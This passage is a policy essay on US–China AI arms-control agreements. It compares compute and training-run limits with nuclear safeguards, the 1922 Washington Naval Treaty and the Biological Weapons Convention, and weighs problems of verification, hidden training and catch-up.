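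Chips for Peace includes a third commitment that resembles the export controls China already treats as hostile. If the group it proposes began without China, Chinese leaders would probably see it as an alliance against them. The group would also have less influence over China as Huawei's chips improved. The proposal is therefore stronger as a way to keep dangerous AI from spreading to smaller states than as a settlement between the two leading powers.

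Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The reactor used heavy water from the United States. O'Keefe's group could reduce this risk by letting other countries use safe models through a supervised service instead of giving them copies. But those countries would then depend on foreign suppliers who could cut them off, as American allies feared in June 2026.

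Nuclear inspectors have a stable threshold to work with, an advantage AI inspectors would lack. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much nearly weapons-ready material within about a month. The physics behind the 8-kilogram figure doesn't change, whereas better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. If a treaty banned training runs above 100 units of compute, after three years a permitted run could achieve what would have taken about 2,300 units when the treaty was signed. The parties would have to lower the limit every year to keep its effect the same.

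Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be copied and sent over the internet. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can take it back, but they can never be sure that they have found every copy of a model. Most enriched uranium also belongs to governments or closely regulated companies, while private firms use AI chips for many purposes, including advertising and medicine. But chips are more like nuclear material than models are, because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the best ones. The nuclear comparison therefore fits limits on building frontier AI much better than limits on using it.

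### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 five countries agreed to limit the most powerful weapons of their day. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun huge shipbuilding programmes, and all three worried about the cost. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegates by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships, including many still under construction. The resulting treaty banned nearly all new battleships for ten years and limited the total weight of each navy's largest ships.

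| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Ratio for battleships and battlecruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60. American codebreakers had read its diplomats' telegrams and knew it would back down. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, argued that the treaty favoured his country, because the much richer United States could otherwise build far more ships.

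Under the treaty, governments could count each other's battleships without inspectors. Each ship took years to build in one of a few known shipyards, where naval attachés could watch the work, so rivals would have had time to respond before a secret battleship was finished. Governments also had to tell one another when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be.

Details were easier to hide. Some Japanese cruisers were about a tenth heavier than the treaty allowed. After it expired, Japan built the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and American intelligence underestimated its size and guns for most of the war that followed. The details of AI are even harder to see from outside.

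The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches but didn't limit their number, so the rivalry soon moved to these ships, and navies built many of the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the number of cruisers because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on how many each needed. The three main naval powers agreed to limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines in London in 1930.

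Aircraft carriers mattered even more in the end. The treaty let the United States and Japan turn a few unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers, and two of the Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. An AI treaty that limited large training runs could likewise push countries to improve their algorithms, copy existing models or use them more. Export controls have already had a similar effect, leading Nvidia to design the weaker H20 chip to sell in China.

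The treaty ended mainly because Japan no longer accepted a lower limit than its rivals. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio and blamed civilian politicians for it. In 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who had pushed the London agreement through against the navy's objections. The army's invasion of Manchuria the following year set Japan further against Britain and the United States. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice. The treaty expired at the end of 1936.

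Even so, it stopped an expensive battleship race for more than a decade. The weaker country accepted inferior limits as the best deal available, but its later leaders saw them as an insult. Any AI treaty with unequal limits might have the same flaw.

Finding an acceptable ratio would be harder for AI. The United States has about nine times China's compute, a far wider gap than the one between the fleets of 1921. If the two countries adopted the naval ratio of 5 to 3 and China kept its present compute, the United States would have to give up about four-fifths of its own. If the United States kept all its compute, China could expand more than fivefold. A limit at the present ratio would require no cuts, but China would have to promise to stay far behind. The two countries might more easily agree on an equal limit for a particular activity, such as the time each laboratory must wait before using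 a new model to build the next one.

### If software can be hidden

Some critics think an AI treaty would be worthless because a government could hide a model on a few disks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is good evidence for this view. It banned biological weapons but created no inspection system, and small laboratories can do both medical and military work. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees.

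The objection is convincing for finished models. No inspector could prove that a country had deleted every copy, and a ban on AI for hacking would be nearly impossible to verify. Training a frontier model is much harder to hide, because it still takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A country could divide 100,000 H100s among a hundred ordinary-looking buildings, each using about 1.4 megawatts, but the chips would then be poorly suited to training one large model.

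Even so, current records are too imprecise to rule out a large secret project. The high and low estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100s, enough for thirteen sites of 100,000. A treaty would therefore need an agreed count of existing chips before it could set a credible limit, and intelligence agencies would have to keep looking for undeclared ones. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to do this, as they already do for nuclear weapons.

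Training runs will become easier to hide as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for dangerous training keeps halving every eight months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 12,500 in two years. A treaty on training could give safety researchers more time, but it is unlikely to control a particular capability indefinitely.

### If talks help the laggard catch up

Another objection is that China, which is behind, would use negotiations to catch up while the United States slowed down. So far the talks have not slowed the United States, which has kept developing AI and has tightened its chip controls. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI.

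The objection is stronger against an agreement that limits capability, though how strong depends largely on the kind of limit. If both countries promised not to go beyond today's best American models, China could catch up in about six months while American laboratories made no progress. If both instead halved their rate of progress, China would need a year to reach America's present level, and America would have moved further ahead by then. But China might still catch up by copying American models, so a limit on speed would have to cover distillation as well as original research.

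A slowdown could also give China time to make more chips. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement of export controls widens the compute gap between 2027 and 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly. If production grows quickly, the gap shrinks. Delay would therefore help China catch up only if its production grows quickly, and nobody yet knows whether it will. A short-term agreement with regular reviews would let Washington respond to changes in China's chip output.

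Chinese leaders worry that a joint slowdown would lock in America's lead. A limit on speed does that, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return, as it did in 1922 when it gave up new fortifications in the Pacific. Access to more chips would be the obvious offer, but it would weaken the compute advantage that lets the United States slow down without falling behind. The United States would give up less by offering a credible share in the benefits of advanced AI, but China would then have to trust an American promise about a technology that America still controlled.
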